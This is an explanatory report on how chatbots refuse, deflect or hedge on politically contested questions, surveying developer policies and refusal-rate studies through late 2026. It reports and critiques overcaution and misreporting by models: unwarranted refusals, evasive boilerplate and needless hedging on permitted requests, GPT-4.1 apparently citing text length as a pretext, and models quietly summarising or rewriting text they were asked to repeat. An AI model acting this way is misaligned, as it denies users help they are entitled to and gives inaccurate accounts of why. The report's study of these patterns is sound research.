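# The costs of refusing or evading politically contested questions

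## What it means for a chatbot to decline a political question

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of writing to generate text. Many people now ask them political questions. In October 2026, the Princeton University researchers Prem and Kshirsagar compared chatbot companies' election policies. They cite a Pew Research Center survey from that year in which 42% of American adults used chatbots to search for information, and a 2024 Bipartisan Policy Center survey in which 27% of voters asked AI tools about elections at least once a month. In a more recent survey, most adults were sceptical of chatbots as a source of political information, though at least a third seemed comfortable asking them.

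A chatbot can decline a political question by refusing outright, changing the subject, or qualifying its reply so heavily that the question stays open. Developers build in this behavior to avoid bias, error and undue influence over voters. Critics reply that users lose information and help, that refusals may affect one political side more than the other, that a model's leanings may persist unseen, and that users may read a message into the non-answer or resent being managed. How serious each of these problems is depends on what exactly the chatbot declined to do, which the word "refusal" alone doesn't specify.

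What it means to decline also depends on the question. A contested political question, such as whether abortion should be legal, is one on which informed people disagree because their values differ. A settled question, such as who won an election or when polls close, is on a political subject but has a checkable answer.

### Six replies to one question

"Should the minimum wage rise?" is a contested question. It is partly empirical (how many jobs would be lost?) and partly about values (how many job losses would a given gain in pay justify?). A chatbot could reply in at least six ways, illustrated here with invented wording.

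| Form of reply | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't discuss political topics." |
| Deflection | "Congress set the first federal minimum wage in 1938, at 25 cents an hour." |
| Hedged answer | "A rise might help some workers and might hurt others, depending on its size and the state of the economy, so it is hard to say." |
| Boilerplate | "This is a complex issue on which people hold many views. I encourage you to consult a range of sources." |
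| Balanced answer | "Supporters argue that a higher floor lifts pay for the worst-paid and costs few jobs. Opponents argue that employers cut hours and hire fewer beginners. Economists disagree about the job losses, and the two camps also weigh a lost job against a raise differently." |
| Opinion | "Yes. The gain to low-paid workers outweighs the jobs likely to disappear." |

The first four replies decline to answer. Deflection is the hardest to notice because everything it says may be true and on topic. A reply is boilerplate if "gun control" could replace "the minimum wage" with no other edits. Boilerplate describes the wording of a reply, so a refusal can be boilerplate too. Hedging is a matter of degree. The hedged reply in the table names at least two things the outcome depends on, and adding some estimates of job losses at different wage levels would make it a decent answer. Researchers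 who count how often chatbots decline have to decide how much hedging counts as declining, and they draw that line in different places.

A balanced answer gives the facts and arguments but withholds the system's own opinion, a practice called reticence. People arguing about chatbots and politics often confuse reticence with declining to answer. A developer who defends "not taking sides" is usually defending reticence, while the critic is thinking of the one-line refusal.

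The boundary is harder to draw when the user asks only for an opinion. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for how its models should behave, gives an example in which a user asks whether the assistant believes in affirmative action. OpenAI marks two replies as acceptable. One sets out what proponents and critics argue and then asks for the user's view. The other disclaims any opinion, offers to present varying perspectives, and asks why the user wants to know. The second reply contains no argument on either side, so it becomes reticence only if the user accepts the offer.

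### Four kinds of request

A user asking about the minimum wage may want a settled fact (what is the minimum wage in Ohio?), an explanation of the debate (why do economists disagree about it?), help arguing one side (write to my senator in favour of a rise), or the chatbot's own view, including advice on how to vote. A chatbot can answer all four requests with "I can't discuss politics", but the user loses something different each time, from a fact that a government website would have supplied to an opinion that many people doubt a chatbot should offer.

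The two things people most often confuse are helping a user argue one side and stating the system's own view. A chatbot that drafts a persuasive letter on request puts the user's position into words, much as a speechwriter does for a client, so a rule against the system taking sides is no reason to refuse. OpenAI treats the two separately. It says the assistant should write an argument that cities should cap buildings at three storeys if a user asks for one, and it marks a refusal as a violation. When a user writes that taxes are bad and asks to have their mind changed, OpenAI likewise rejects the reply that everyone is entitled to their opinion.

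Election questions fall into more than one of these categories. Prem and Kshirsagar sort them into voting procedure, live results, candidate and ballot information, and the generation of campaign material. Procedure and results are settled matters. Candidate and ballot information includes both facts, such as who is standing, and judgments, such as whether a ballot measure is wise.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, turn distinctions of this sort into a decision tree that developers could follow. The system first determines whether the user wants information or an opinion. If the user wants information, the system checks whether the facts are in dispute. If they are not, as with "Where can I vote?", it should answer. If they are, it has to judge whether the user is asking in good faith, and it refuses if the user is pressing a conspiracy theory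 in bad faith.

For opinions, the first check in the decision tree is whether the request forces a viewpoint, for example by telling the system to respond as a Republican. If so, the system may give a slanted reply, provided it labels the slant. Otherwise, a question with little or no debate (should we have slavery?) gets a direct answer. A debated question gets a survey of the positions if a balanced overview is feasible, as it is for gun control. "Who is the best president?" has too many possible answers for a balanced overview, so the system should preferably give partial information or a related reply rather than refuse outright.

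Fisher and colleagues offer the decision tree as one illustration and concede that it is rigid. They say "Is climate change caused by human activity?" is a hard case because people interpret the tree's branching questions differently. Deciding that a fact is "in dispute" is itself a political act.

### Definitions and what each response gives up

The same paper contains the most explicit definitions of declining in this literature. In what follows, M is the system, x is the user's input and M(x) is the reply.

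- *Refusal*: M(x) = ∅. The reply is empty of content. In practice there are words on the screen, but they carry nothing about the subject.
- *Avoidance*, which is deflection in plainer language: dist(M(x), {y\*}) > k. Here y\* is a direct answer, dist measures how far apart two texts are in meaning, and k is a chosen threshold. The reply counts as avoidance when its distance from a direct answer exceeds k.
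- *Reasonable pluralism*, which corresponds to the balanced answer: M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ}. The reply consists of all m reasonable viewpoints on the question.

Fisher and colleagues add a further response, output transparency, in which the system gives a slanted answer and describes the slant.

The notation is less exact than it looks. The distance condition alone would also count a nonsensical reply as avoidance, because only the accompanying prose requires the reply to be related to the question. The paper also describes y\* both as a direct response and as the response the user prefers, and these differ when a user is hoping for agreement. "Reasonable" is undefined. The term comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who, as the paper notes, left it vague on purpose. Hedged answers and boilerplate have no formula of their own. Boilerplate presumably counts as avoidance because it is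 far from any direct answer, while a hedged answer could fall on either side of k.

Fisher and colleagues then rate each response on five criteria: utility (the user gets helpful information), safety (nobody is harmed), clarity (the reply is easy to interpret), fairness (the reply treats all viewpoints impartially) and user agency (the user controls what they can find out).

| Response | Utility | Safety | Clarity | Fairness | User agency |
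|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | gives up | secures | secures | secures | gives up |
| Avoidance | secures | secures | gives up | secures | gives up |
| Reasonable pluralism | secures | gives up | gives up | secures | secures |
| Output transparency | secures | gives up | secures | gives up | secures |

These are the paper's judgements, and nobody has measured them. Its discussion qualifies several. The paper describes refusal as safe but warns that refusing can do harm, for instance by keeping members of a minority from learning their rights. It describes refusal as fair only when each reply is considered separately, because a system that refuses requests from one side more than the other is biased overall, even if each refusal looks neutral.

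The paper credits avoidance with utility because a related fact is better than no answer. This is generous, since in one of its examples a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools and learns that schools serve children aged 5 to 18. A more relevant fact, such as that the current share is 30%, may look like an endorsement of that share.

Reasonable pluralism is less clear because its long replies can overwhelm the reader, and because presenting a weak view beside a strong one may suggest that they are equally credible. Still, by these criteria it keeps both benefits that refusal gives up, so the case for refusing a contested question has to rest on safety or clarity.

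### How developers produce it

Chatbots decline political questions partly because of how they are trained on preferences. Developers collect pairs of replies, have people or another model judge which is better, and adjust the system to produce more replies like the preferred ones. When the judges are human, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the judges favour replies that avoid politics, the system learns to avoid it. Fisher and colleagues describe how developers could adapt existing safety methods to teach this avoidance, by training on curated examples of requests to refuse and rewarding appropriate refusals. Because the model learns a tendency from examples, it may also refuse harmless requests that resemble them.

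Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, also trains on written character traits, and has done so since early 2024. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists several of these, written in the first person, and explains that reinforcement learning rewards the model for replies closer to them. One commits Claude to discussing political issues in an objective and balanced way. Another commits it to answering so that nobody could identify it as either conservative or liberal. A third, covering abortion rights, gun control, immigration and similar subjects, calls for information or perspectives "without expressing personal opinions or taking sides". These three traits call for reticence, and a further one goes beyond that by ruling out rhetoric that "could unduly alter people's political views". Anthropic also wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, well enough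 that people who hold the view would recognise it as theirs. These last two aims can conflict, for example when a user requests a stirring essay on the minimum wage, and how Claude should respond then depends on what counts as "unduly".

System prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, are a lighter tool because a company can rewrite them without retraining the model. Anthropic uses its prompt on Claude.ai to ask for even-handedness and reports that this makes a substantial difference, though it is not foolproof. Businesses that build their own products on Claude do not have to keep the instruction. OpenAI gives developers similar latitude. In one of its examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and saying that it has no opinions, which is acceptable in ChatGPT, becomes a violation. The same model can therefore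 be partisan in one app even if it is reticent in another.

Finally, a separate filter outside the model can check the user's message or the draft reply, using a fixed list of terms or a second model trained to classify text. Fisher and colleagues mention OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard, both built for safety. They know of no classifier designed for political bias, and note that it would be hard to choose the score at which such a filter should be triggered. A filter could also pass political questions to another model trained to avoid them.

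Users and researchers usually cannot tell which of these layers produced a refusal. Researchers who query a model directly may bypass the system prompt and filters that ordinary users get, so any refusal rate they report applies only to the product and configuration they tested.

### Why developers want it

The main worry about chatbots answering political questions is that they will influence users' views. Fisher and colleagues cite experiments in which politically slanted models shifted users' opinions and decisions, and the effect can persist even when users know about the slant. Newspaper columnists also influence readers, but they don't hold private conversations with a large part of the electorate. Anthropic says that a model that argues more persuasively for one side fails to help users judge independently. Humility is another reason to decline, since people reasonably disagree on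 contested questions and it is hard to know which view is best. A company that trains its model to pick one is choosing for everyone who asks.

Trust is another reason to decline. Both Anthropic and OpenAI want people across the political spectrum to use their products, and a chatbot with a known party preference would lose many of them. The risk of error is also a reason, especially for settled questions whose answers change. A model that learned last year's registration deadline can keep someone from voting, so it is reasonable to send people to an official source.

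Campaign use raises a narrower concern about persuasion aimed at a particular person or group. OpenAI has its model decline to write a letter that exploits a named neighbour's insecurities, or posts that exploit the economic anxieties of young adults in Britain. It applies the same limit when users ask for persuasion tailored to themselves, because anyone could pose as the person they hope to manipulate. Even when it declines, the model is supposed to offer general arguments, and a bare "I can't help with that" counts as a violation.

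Apart from the concerns about targeting and stale facts, these reasons support reticence. The risk of swaying a voter is a reason to keep the system's opinion out of the reply, but it is little reason to leave out what each side argues unless the developer doubts that the model can describe those arguments fairly. Some developers have had that doubt. It is the strongest reason for refusing contested questions altogether, though it weakens as models get better at balance.

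### The rules in October 2026

Developers' published rules have moved away from refusal. Prem and Kshirsagar distinguish four ways of handling an election question: including facts from a trusted source in the reply, answering in neutral terms, redirecting to an outside source, and refusing. OpenAI now works with Democracy Works, a voting-information organisation, on procedural questions and with the Associated Press on live vote counts. Anthropic shows a banner that links to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service, and has Claude search the web for results. Claude also occasionally refuses. Google generally restricted Gemini's election answers in 2024 and now permits them, but it still relies on redirection.

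The researchers found no election policy specific to Meta's assistant, xAI's Grok or Microsoft's Copilot. They suggest that firms may be more willing to answer because they believe they know how to put neutrality into practice. The researchers did not test whether any of the policies work.

OpenAI's rule on contested questions is the most detailed. Under the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the model should give context on moral questions such as euthanasia without taking a stance, but state plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. In a section headed "No topic is off limits", OpenAI writes that "refusing to discuss a polarizing topic or event is itself a form of agenda". Its example is a question about Tiananmen Square, where the violations are a flat refusal and a deflection that pleasantly describes the square's monuments but leaves out the massacre. Needless hedging is also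 a violation. Asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model should answer yes, without remarks about complexity and differing perspectives.

OpenAI has since revised its Model Spec. In December 2025, it announced principles for users under 18 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, OpenAI keeps objectivity as a default that only an explicit instruction can override, and repeats its promise never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. The rule against avoiding topics is a lower-ranking "guideline". OpenAI explains that context alone can shift such defaults, so a shop's customer-service bot can presumably avoid politics without breaking any rule. OpenAI also writes that the Model Spec describes the model and not the whole product, so it doesn't cover the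 filters.

OpenAI and Anthropic now both treat unwarranted refusal as a possible sign of bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists it as one of five forms of bias, and Anthropic scores refusals in its own bias tests. Anthropic regularly revises Claude's character traits, but the aims that Prem and Kshirsagar attribute to Claude in October 2026 match those Anthropic published in November 2025: to give balanced information, use neutral terminology, make the strongest case for most viewpoints when asked, and offer no unsolicited opinions.

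Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, directs US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order covers only government purchases, so it does not dictate how a company's public chatbot must answer a voter.

All of these are statements of intent. OpenAI writes its Model Spec up to about three months ahead of its models' actual behaviour, and acknowledges that training can produce behaviour the document forbids.

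## How often models decline, and on which questions

Depending on the test, a leading model refuses almost no political requests, a few in every hundred, or more than four in five. Much of that variation comes from how the researchers asked the questions and what they counted as a refusal.

### How researchers arrive at a refusal rate

A researcher picks a set of prompts, sends each one to the model and labels every reply. People can do the labelling, or a program that looks for stock phrases, or a second language model (a "grader") that follows written instructions. The rest is division:

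refusal rate = replies labelled as refusals ÷ all replies

An early check of ChatGPT shows how much a refusal rate depends on the steps taken before it is calculated. In 2023, a paper claimed that ChatGPT agreed with Democrats the vast majority of the time. This puzzled the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, because OpenAI had said that it trained ChatGPT to refuse to give opinions on controversial political questions. For *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* (2023), they put the paper's 62 questions to ChatGPT themselves, including whether a freer market makes for a freer people. GPT-4 refused to give an opinion on 52 (84%), answered five directly, and on the other five said it had no opinions and then offered one. GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version, refused 33 (53%) and answered 24.

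When Narayanan and Kapoor then made the models pick a multiple-choice option, both gave a direct response about 80% of the time, even though GPT-4 had refused most of the same questions in the earlier format. The original paper had used an even tighter format, with all the questions in one prompt and an instruction to leave out any explanation, and it recorded no refusals. It had also tested an older model that ChatGPT no longer used. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the multiple-choice results had little practical importance, since people don't talk to chatbots that way.

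Narayanan and Kapoor's result depends as much on how they labeled replies as on their prompts. They counted a reply as a refusal if it gave no opinion, even if it acknowledged different viewpoints, or if it only reported what a third party, such as economists, believed. The 84% is therefore the share of questions on which GPT-4 withheld its own view, and some of those replies may have been decent balanced answers. Narayanan and Kapoor think chatbots should never express personal opinions, so by their standard even 84% was too low, though they credited GPT-4 with doing much better than GPT-3.5.

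### What counts as a refusal

Later studies define refusal differently. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test of how models handle international conflicts, separates full refusals from partial ones. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused fully in 21.1% of its replies and never partially. Qwen3.5-122B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused fully in 22.2% and partially in 21.2%. The two models' refusal rates are therefore similar if only full refusals count, but Qwen's is about twice GPT-OSS's if partial refusals are included.

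A grader's instructions can determine which responses count as refusals. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examines models that draft or edit social media posts on contested topics. Its grader was told not to count a response as a refusal if the text could itself be a social media post, even if it moralized or argued against engaging with someone else's post. Under this rule, a user who asked for a post against gun control and received a short sermon on civility would count as having been helped. The rule made sense for its only purpose, which was to discard unusable text before analysing the rest, but it would be a poor guide to what users experience.

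Fisher and colleagues labelled responses with several categories, including refusal, avoidance and pluralism as defined earlier, instead of a yes or no. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1, all since replaced by newer models. One set of 48 questions reworded statements from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as requests for an opinion. Fisher and colleagues thought these deserved a direct answer. Claude avoided eight of them (16.7%) and surveyed viewpoints on another 68.8%. GPT-4o answered 64.6% directly.

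Claude's surveys of viewpoints are arguably the more interesting failure. Surveying viewpoints is reasonable when the question is about gun control but odd when it is whether people should be free from torture, and a test that counted only refusals would not have counted any of these surveys as failures. Claude also avoided 11.8% of good-faith questions about conspiracy theories, more than the other models did. GPT-4o surveyed the positions on 99.3% of ordinary contested questions and gave factual answers to 88.6% of 44 questions about voting.

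These percentages are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. GPT-4o labelled the replies, including its own, which came out closest to the behaviour the researchers wanted. When two people checked 15 replies from each set of questions, the agreement rate was 75%. At that rate, a count as small as eight could easily change.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

The most detailed test by a developer is Anthropic's, published in November 2025. It uses paired prompts, which match except for the political side they favour. One pair, for example, deals with Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs, one for each combination of 150 topics and nine types of task. The tasks include arguing a position, writing a persuasive essay, telling a story or a joke, weighing the evidence for a claim, and saying whether the model would support something. Most are requests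 for help, and only a few are questions about the model's own views.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on even-handedness, opposing perspectives and refusals. The even-handedness grade measured whether the two replies in a pair were similarly deep, engaged and well evidenced. The opposing-perspectives grade measured whether replies included caveats and counterarguments, and the refusal grade recorded whether the model had declined to help or answer.

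Of the six models, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused the most requests, at 9%. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3%, and xAI's Grok 4 refused almost none. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Opus 4.1 95%, Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of its replies. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 35%, a figure Anthropic first published as 28% and corrected eleven days later.

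Anthropic designed the test, chose the prompts and had one of its own models grade itself and its competitors, which could have biased the results. In response, Anthropic released the prompts and grading instructions and tried other graders. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 on about 94% of individual pairs and with GPT-5 on about 92%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. This is decent evidence that Sonnet 4.5 wasn't simply favouring Claude, although high agreement between models could also mean that they share blind spots.

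The check on refusals is weaker. Anthropic compared the overall refusal scores that different graders gave each model, and reports correlations of 0.91 between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, and 0.82 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. A high correlation means that two graders put the models in much the same order, but they could still disagree about how many refusals there were. If one grader found twice as many as the other for every model, the correlation would still be perfect.

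The graders also scored boilerplate differently. According to an Anthropic appendix covering 250 prompts, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies as even-handed when one of them only acknowledged that the issue is complex and that people see it differently, while Claude marked such pairs down. These grades measured even-handedness, but anyone counting refusals also has to decide whether such a reply counts as an answer.

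Anthropic lists other limits. It ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change even-handedness. The test mostly covers American politics and looks at a single reply to a short prompt, so it doesn't show whether a model gives way or holds firm when the user pushes back. It also weights every topic equally, so a refusal on a question that millions of people ask counts the same as a refusal on one that hardly anybody asks.

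### Figures from 2026

Researchers outside Anthropic have since run a similar test. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a public set of paired requests and the same three measures as Anthropic.

| Model | Refusal rate | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | near 0% | Anthropic, 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3% | Anthropic, 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5% | Anthropic, 2025 |
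| Llama 4 Maverick | 9% | Anthropic, 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | Phan and colleagues, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% | Phan and colleagues, 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | Phan and colleagues, 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | Phan and colleagues, 2026 |
| Grok 4.3 | 10% | Phan and colleagues, 2026 |

The table supports the conclusion that current models refuse somewhere between 1% and 10% of requests of this kind. It doesn't show that Grok grew more cautious over time while Claude stayed the same, because the grader changed between the two runs and the settings may have too. The grader was again one of the models being tested. Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 for their reported results, and it had the lowest refusal rate. Other graders ranked the models the same way, at least on the paper's own measures.

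For one of those measures, Phan and colleagues had the grader score replies to a different set of political prompts as helpful, partially helpful or unhelpful, marking down hedging and moralizing as well as refusal. GPT-5.5 scored 76.3%. Since it refused only 1% of requests in the other set, it probably lost most of those marks for something other than refusing, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the prompts differ.

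Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the testing reports it publishes with its models, add a little evidence. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the model as substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions, and notes a tendency towards over-elaborate refusals. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, a category much wider than politics.

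Anthropic's *election safeguards update* describes a test with 600 prompts, half of them harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or all but about one. Mixing the two kinds is a good idea because a model can't score well by refusing everything. But Anthropic decides which requests are legitimate, and a user who disagrees with its policy would count the refusals differently.

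### OpenAI's five measures

OpenAI's October 2025 test of political bias uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each question has five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. In the neutral version of the immigration question, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. In the charged conservative version, the user complains of an invasion and asks why the military isn't making the border safer.

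A version of GPT-5 then grades each reply on five measures:

- user invalidation, meaning language that dismisses the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting their words in scare quotes
- user escalation, meaning language that picks up the user's political stance and amplifies it
- personal political expression, in which the model presents political opinions as its own
- asymmetric coverage, in which the reply stresses one side when the user hasn't asked for one side
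- political refusals, in which the model declines to engage without a valid reason under OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI calls political refusals rare but doesn't publish a rate for them. It does publish overall bias scores, which run from 0 to 1, with lower scores being better. The worst were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, both older models, and OpenAI puts the GPT-5 models about 30% lower. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote didn't score zero. Charged prompts produced moderate bias, and liberal ones produced more than conservative ones. The bias usually took the form of personal opinion, asymmetric coverage or escalation.

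OpenAI's refusal measure is also hard to compare with others because of how it defines a refusal. The grader decides both whether the model refused and whether OpenAI's rules justified it, so a refusal that the rules permit doesn't count, even if it annoys the user. OpenAI separately estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. That figure covers recipes, homework and computer code as well as politics, so readers can learn almost nothing from it about how ChatGPT responds to questions about abortion.

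### One model, open and closed

*Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, reports very different results for some of the same models. In late 2025, Brookings researchers gave seven chatbots two quizzes that place people on a political scale. The Political Compass Test asks how much people agree with 62 statements, and the Pew Research Center's typology quiz has 16 questions. The researchers asked each chatbot for its preferences, listed the possible answers and told it to choose one. If it refused, they repeated the instruction up to five times. They asked each question in a new chat and generated three responses.

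Google's Gemini refused throughout, with the explanation that an AI has no political beliefs or preferences. Most of the others answered after one or two reminders. Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered, always with added context about the debate. Its successor, Sonnet 4.5, refused far more often despite repeated reminders, and when it chose an option, it sometimes added that the choice was arbitrary and made only because the user insisted. Brookings inferred from this that Anthropic may have added safeguards that encourage refusals on political questions.

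Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of requests in Anthropic's test, but both results can be right. Most of Anthropic's prompts ask for an essay, an argument or an assessment of evidence, and Sonnet 4.5 evidently supplied them. Even when a prompt asks whether the model would support a policy, the model can set out both sides, and a grader will probably accept that as engagement. The quizzes don't allow such a reply, because the only permitted answers are degrees of agreement. A model trained to discuss politics without taking sides will do well on Anthropic's test and refuse most of the quiz questions.

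This makes the Brookings finding good evidence that Google and Anthropic had made it hard to extract a political opinion, but weaker evidence of a general reluctance to discuss politics than it first appears. If Brookings had counted only first replies, before any reminders, more of the chatbots would have looked unwilling to answer, and the study wouldn't have shown how easily most of them changed course. When Pew's quiz asked for a rating of Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100, nearly all the chatbots either gave both parties 50 or didn't respond.

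### Which subjects draw refusals

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) is the survey with the widest range of topics, and it doesn't ask models for opinions. Its automated audit, AI Watchman, gives models text from Wikipedia after the words "repeat after me". The text comes from 3,121 pages on 421 topics, 401 from the Pew Research Center's research areas and 20 that Chinese censors often suppress. Every two weeks, the system sends the pages to the models again and searches the replies for error codes and phrases such as "I can't repeat".

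Dai and colleagues expected models to refuse few encyclopedia articles, since these should give little cause for refusal, and the rates were low. In September 2025, GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%. DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. OpenAI's moderation filter, which the audit tested separately, flagged 2.4%.

The models differed widely in which topics they refused. GPT-4.1 most often refused pages about American political figures, with Joe Biden first, then Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. GPT-5's few refusals were mostly on politics and government, religion in society, and the social effects of technology. DeepSeek refused about 31% of pages on the sensitive Chinese topics, while GPT-5 refused 0.4% of them. Violence accounted for 81.5% of what the OpenAI filter flagged. The filter flagged biographical material on Biden that described the car accident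 in which his first wife and daughter died, so a page about a politician can be blocked for nonpolitical reasons.

GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as a reason in 69.8% of its refusals, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5. Without those refusals, GPT-4.1's higher rate drops to about 1.2%, almost the same as GPT-5's. But Dai and colleagues doubted this explanation. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China because it was impractically long, yet it repeated something longer in more than 380 cases in the audit. If length is a pretext, these refusals should be included in GPT-4.1's rate.

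Because the audit is run repeatedly, it can catch changes that no company announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, during heavy news coverage of the Gaza ceasefire talks, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5 went from refusing none of the abortion pages to refusing 20%, and GPT-4.1 reached 30% shortly afterwards. Texas legislators were passing a bill against abortion medication at the time. Dai and colleagues raise the possibility of a link but say they can only speculate.

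These jumps involve only a few pages. A topic has at most ten pages, so the rise on Israel amounts to four pages or fewer, and the rise in GPT-5's abortion refusals came from just two, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". A model can also answer the same prompt differently on different days, so the researchers repeated some prompts 100 times. GPT refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. It explicitly refused the main "Abortion" page 88 times and failed to repeat it the other 12. GPT-4.1 also refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular audit. The change on abortion is therefore likely to be real, but a single try per page can miss a refusal that usually occurs. The audit relies on single tries partly because each round with GPT-5 cost between $150 and $210.

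Phrase matching also misses replies that fail to comply without using any of the phrases. When asked to repeat a passage about Taiwan, DeepSeek instead produced text calling the island an inalienable part of China. GPT-5 sometimes offered a summary or a version with passages removed. Dai and colleagues left these replies out of their refusal rates, and they describe them as increasingly common. A falling refusal rate may therefore partly reflect a change in how models decline.

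Refusal rates still vary by subject in more recent models. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which tests whether models adopt the ideology of a user whose biography they are given, found that Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of prompts on abortion but only 4.5% on Gaza and 2.5% on Ukraine, a difference that its overall refusal rate doesn't show. Gemini and GPT-6 Luna also refused most often on abortion, at 30% and 17%. Meta's Llama models, by contrast, refused mainly on Gaza, Indigenous rights, abortion and Ukraine, and rarely on climate, healthcare or gun control. All these figures are from the first attempt, before the researchers resubmitted refused prompts.

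How often models refuse may depend less on how contested a subject is than on how the request is worded. *DeflectBench* (2026) asks four models to write fallacious arguments, such as personal attacks and changes of subject, about 80 claims. The models refused 23.2% of requests about contested claims and 27.1% of requests about plainly true ones. Wording made a far larger difference, and under one framing, called "coach", refusals fell almost to zero for every model. A model may refuse to write bad arguments for reasons unrelated to politics, so the result doesn't transfer directly to honest questions. But it suggests that two audits of the same subjects could report very different refusal rates because of a few words at the start of each prompt.

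### The app and the developer connection

Most audits reach models through an application programming interface (API), which developers use to build their own products. Researchers can use it to send thousands of prompts automatically, but it may lack the consumer chatbot's system prompt, filters, web search and memory. Dai and colleagues had to approximate ChatGPT by combining the model's replies with the results of OpenAI's separate filter.

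Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good reported errors in chatbots' answers to voters. An Anthropic spokesperson objected that part of the testing went through the API, where some of Claude's key safeguards might not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and the website and found them similar, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The dispute was about accuracy, so the comparison doesn't establish that refusal rates also match.

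In CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers tested ChatGPT through people's own accounts. In five states with competitive Senate races, 160 users installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT a set of election questions during the last days of the campaign. Two other models judged the replies. ChatGPT explicitly recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. This count doesn't show how many of the other 574 answers contained information useful for deciding how to vote.

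About a week after the election, the researchers repeated the exercise with 167 users from the same states. This time ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, or 5.5%, they report in *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026). Before the vote, 78% of the answers to requests for voting advice had cited Democracy Works, OpenAI's partner for voting information, and afterwards none did. The researchers now asked whom the user should have voted for, and this change in wording may explain part of the difference. The missing citations suggest that OpenAI had also changed the product.

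## Information and help that users lose

When a chatbot doesn't answer a question, the user often has other sources, so the loss depends on how easily they can find the same information or help elsewhere. A polling-place address, for example, is much easier to find than help writing a letter to a senator.

### Four kinds of loss

Information about voting procedure is the easiest to replace, because American states publish deadlines and polling places on official websites. Checking these sites after a refusal takes a minute or two, but a user who gives up and guesses may lose their vote.

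Candidates' positions take more work to research. Several voters interviewed for NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) use chatbots for down-ballot races, which are for lesser offices and get little news coverage. Others use them to make tables comparing candidates for governor or to check viral claims. One West Virginia voter had once raised politics with ChatGPT and got only "I can't help you with that." In September 2026, he spent hours going through his ballot with it. ChatGPT wouldn't tell him how to vote, but it offered to compare the candidates on criteria he chose. A link to the state's election website would have helped him less, since such sites generally list candidates without comparing them.

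Users don't necessarily lose information when a chatbot withholds a recommendation, and they can get less when it gives one. Before the November 2026 midterms, ChatGPT usually responded to requests for voting advice by laying out each candidate's positions and leaving the choice to the user. In one reply from the week after the vote, CITP Blog reports, ChatGPT named the Democrat James Talarico as the closest match for a Texan worried about corporate corruption, then gave a table of Talarico's positions alone, so the user learned less about the other candidates.

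When an assistant refuses a politically contested question, the user mainly loses the chance to ask follow-up questions, such as what a study measured or how the other side replies. The arguments are easy to find elsewhere in some form, and someone who wants to know why economists disagree about the minimum wage can find plenty of articles. But the user may end up on a page that argues only one side, which a developer worried about undue influence has little reason to prefer.

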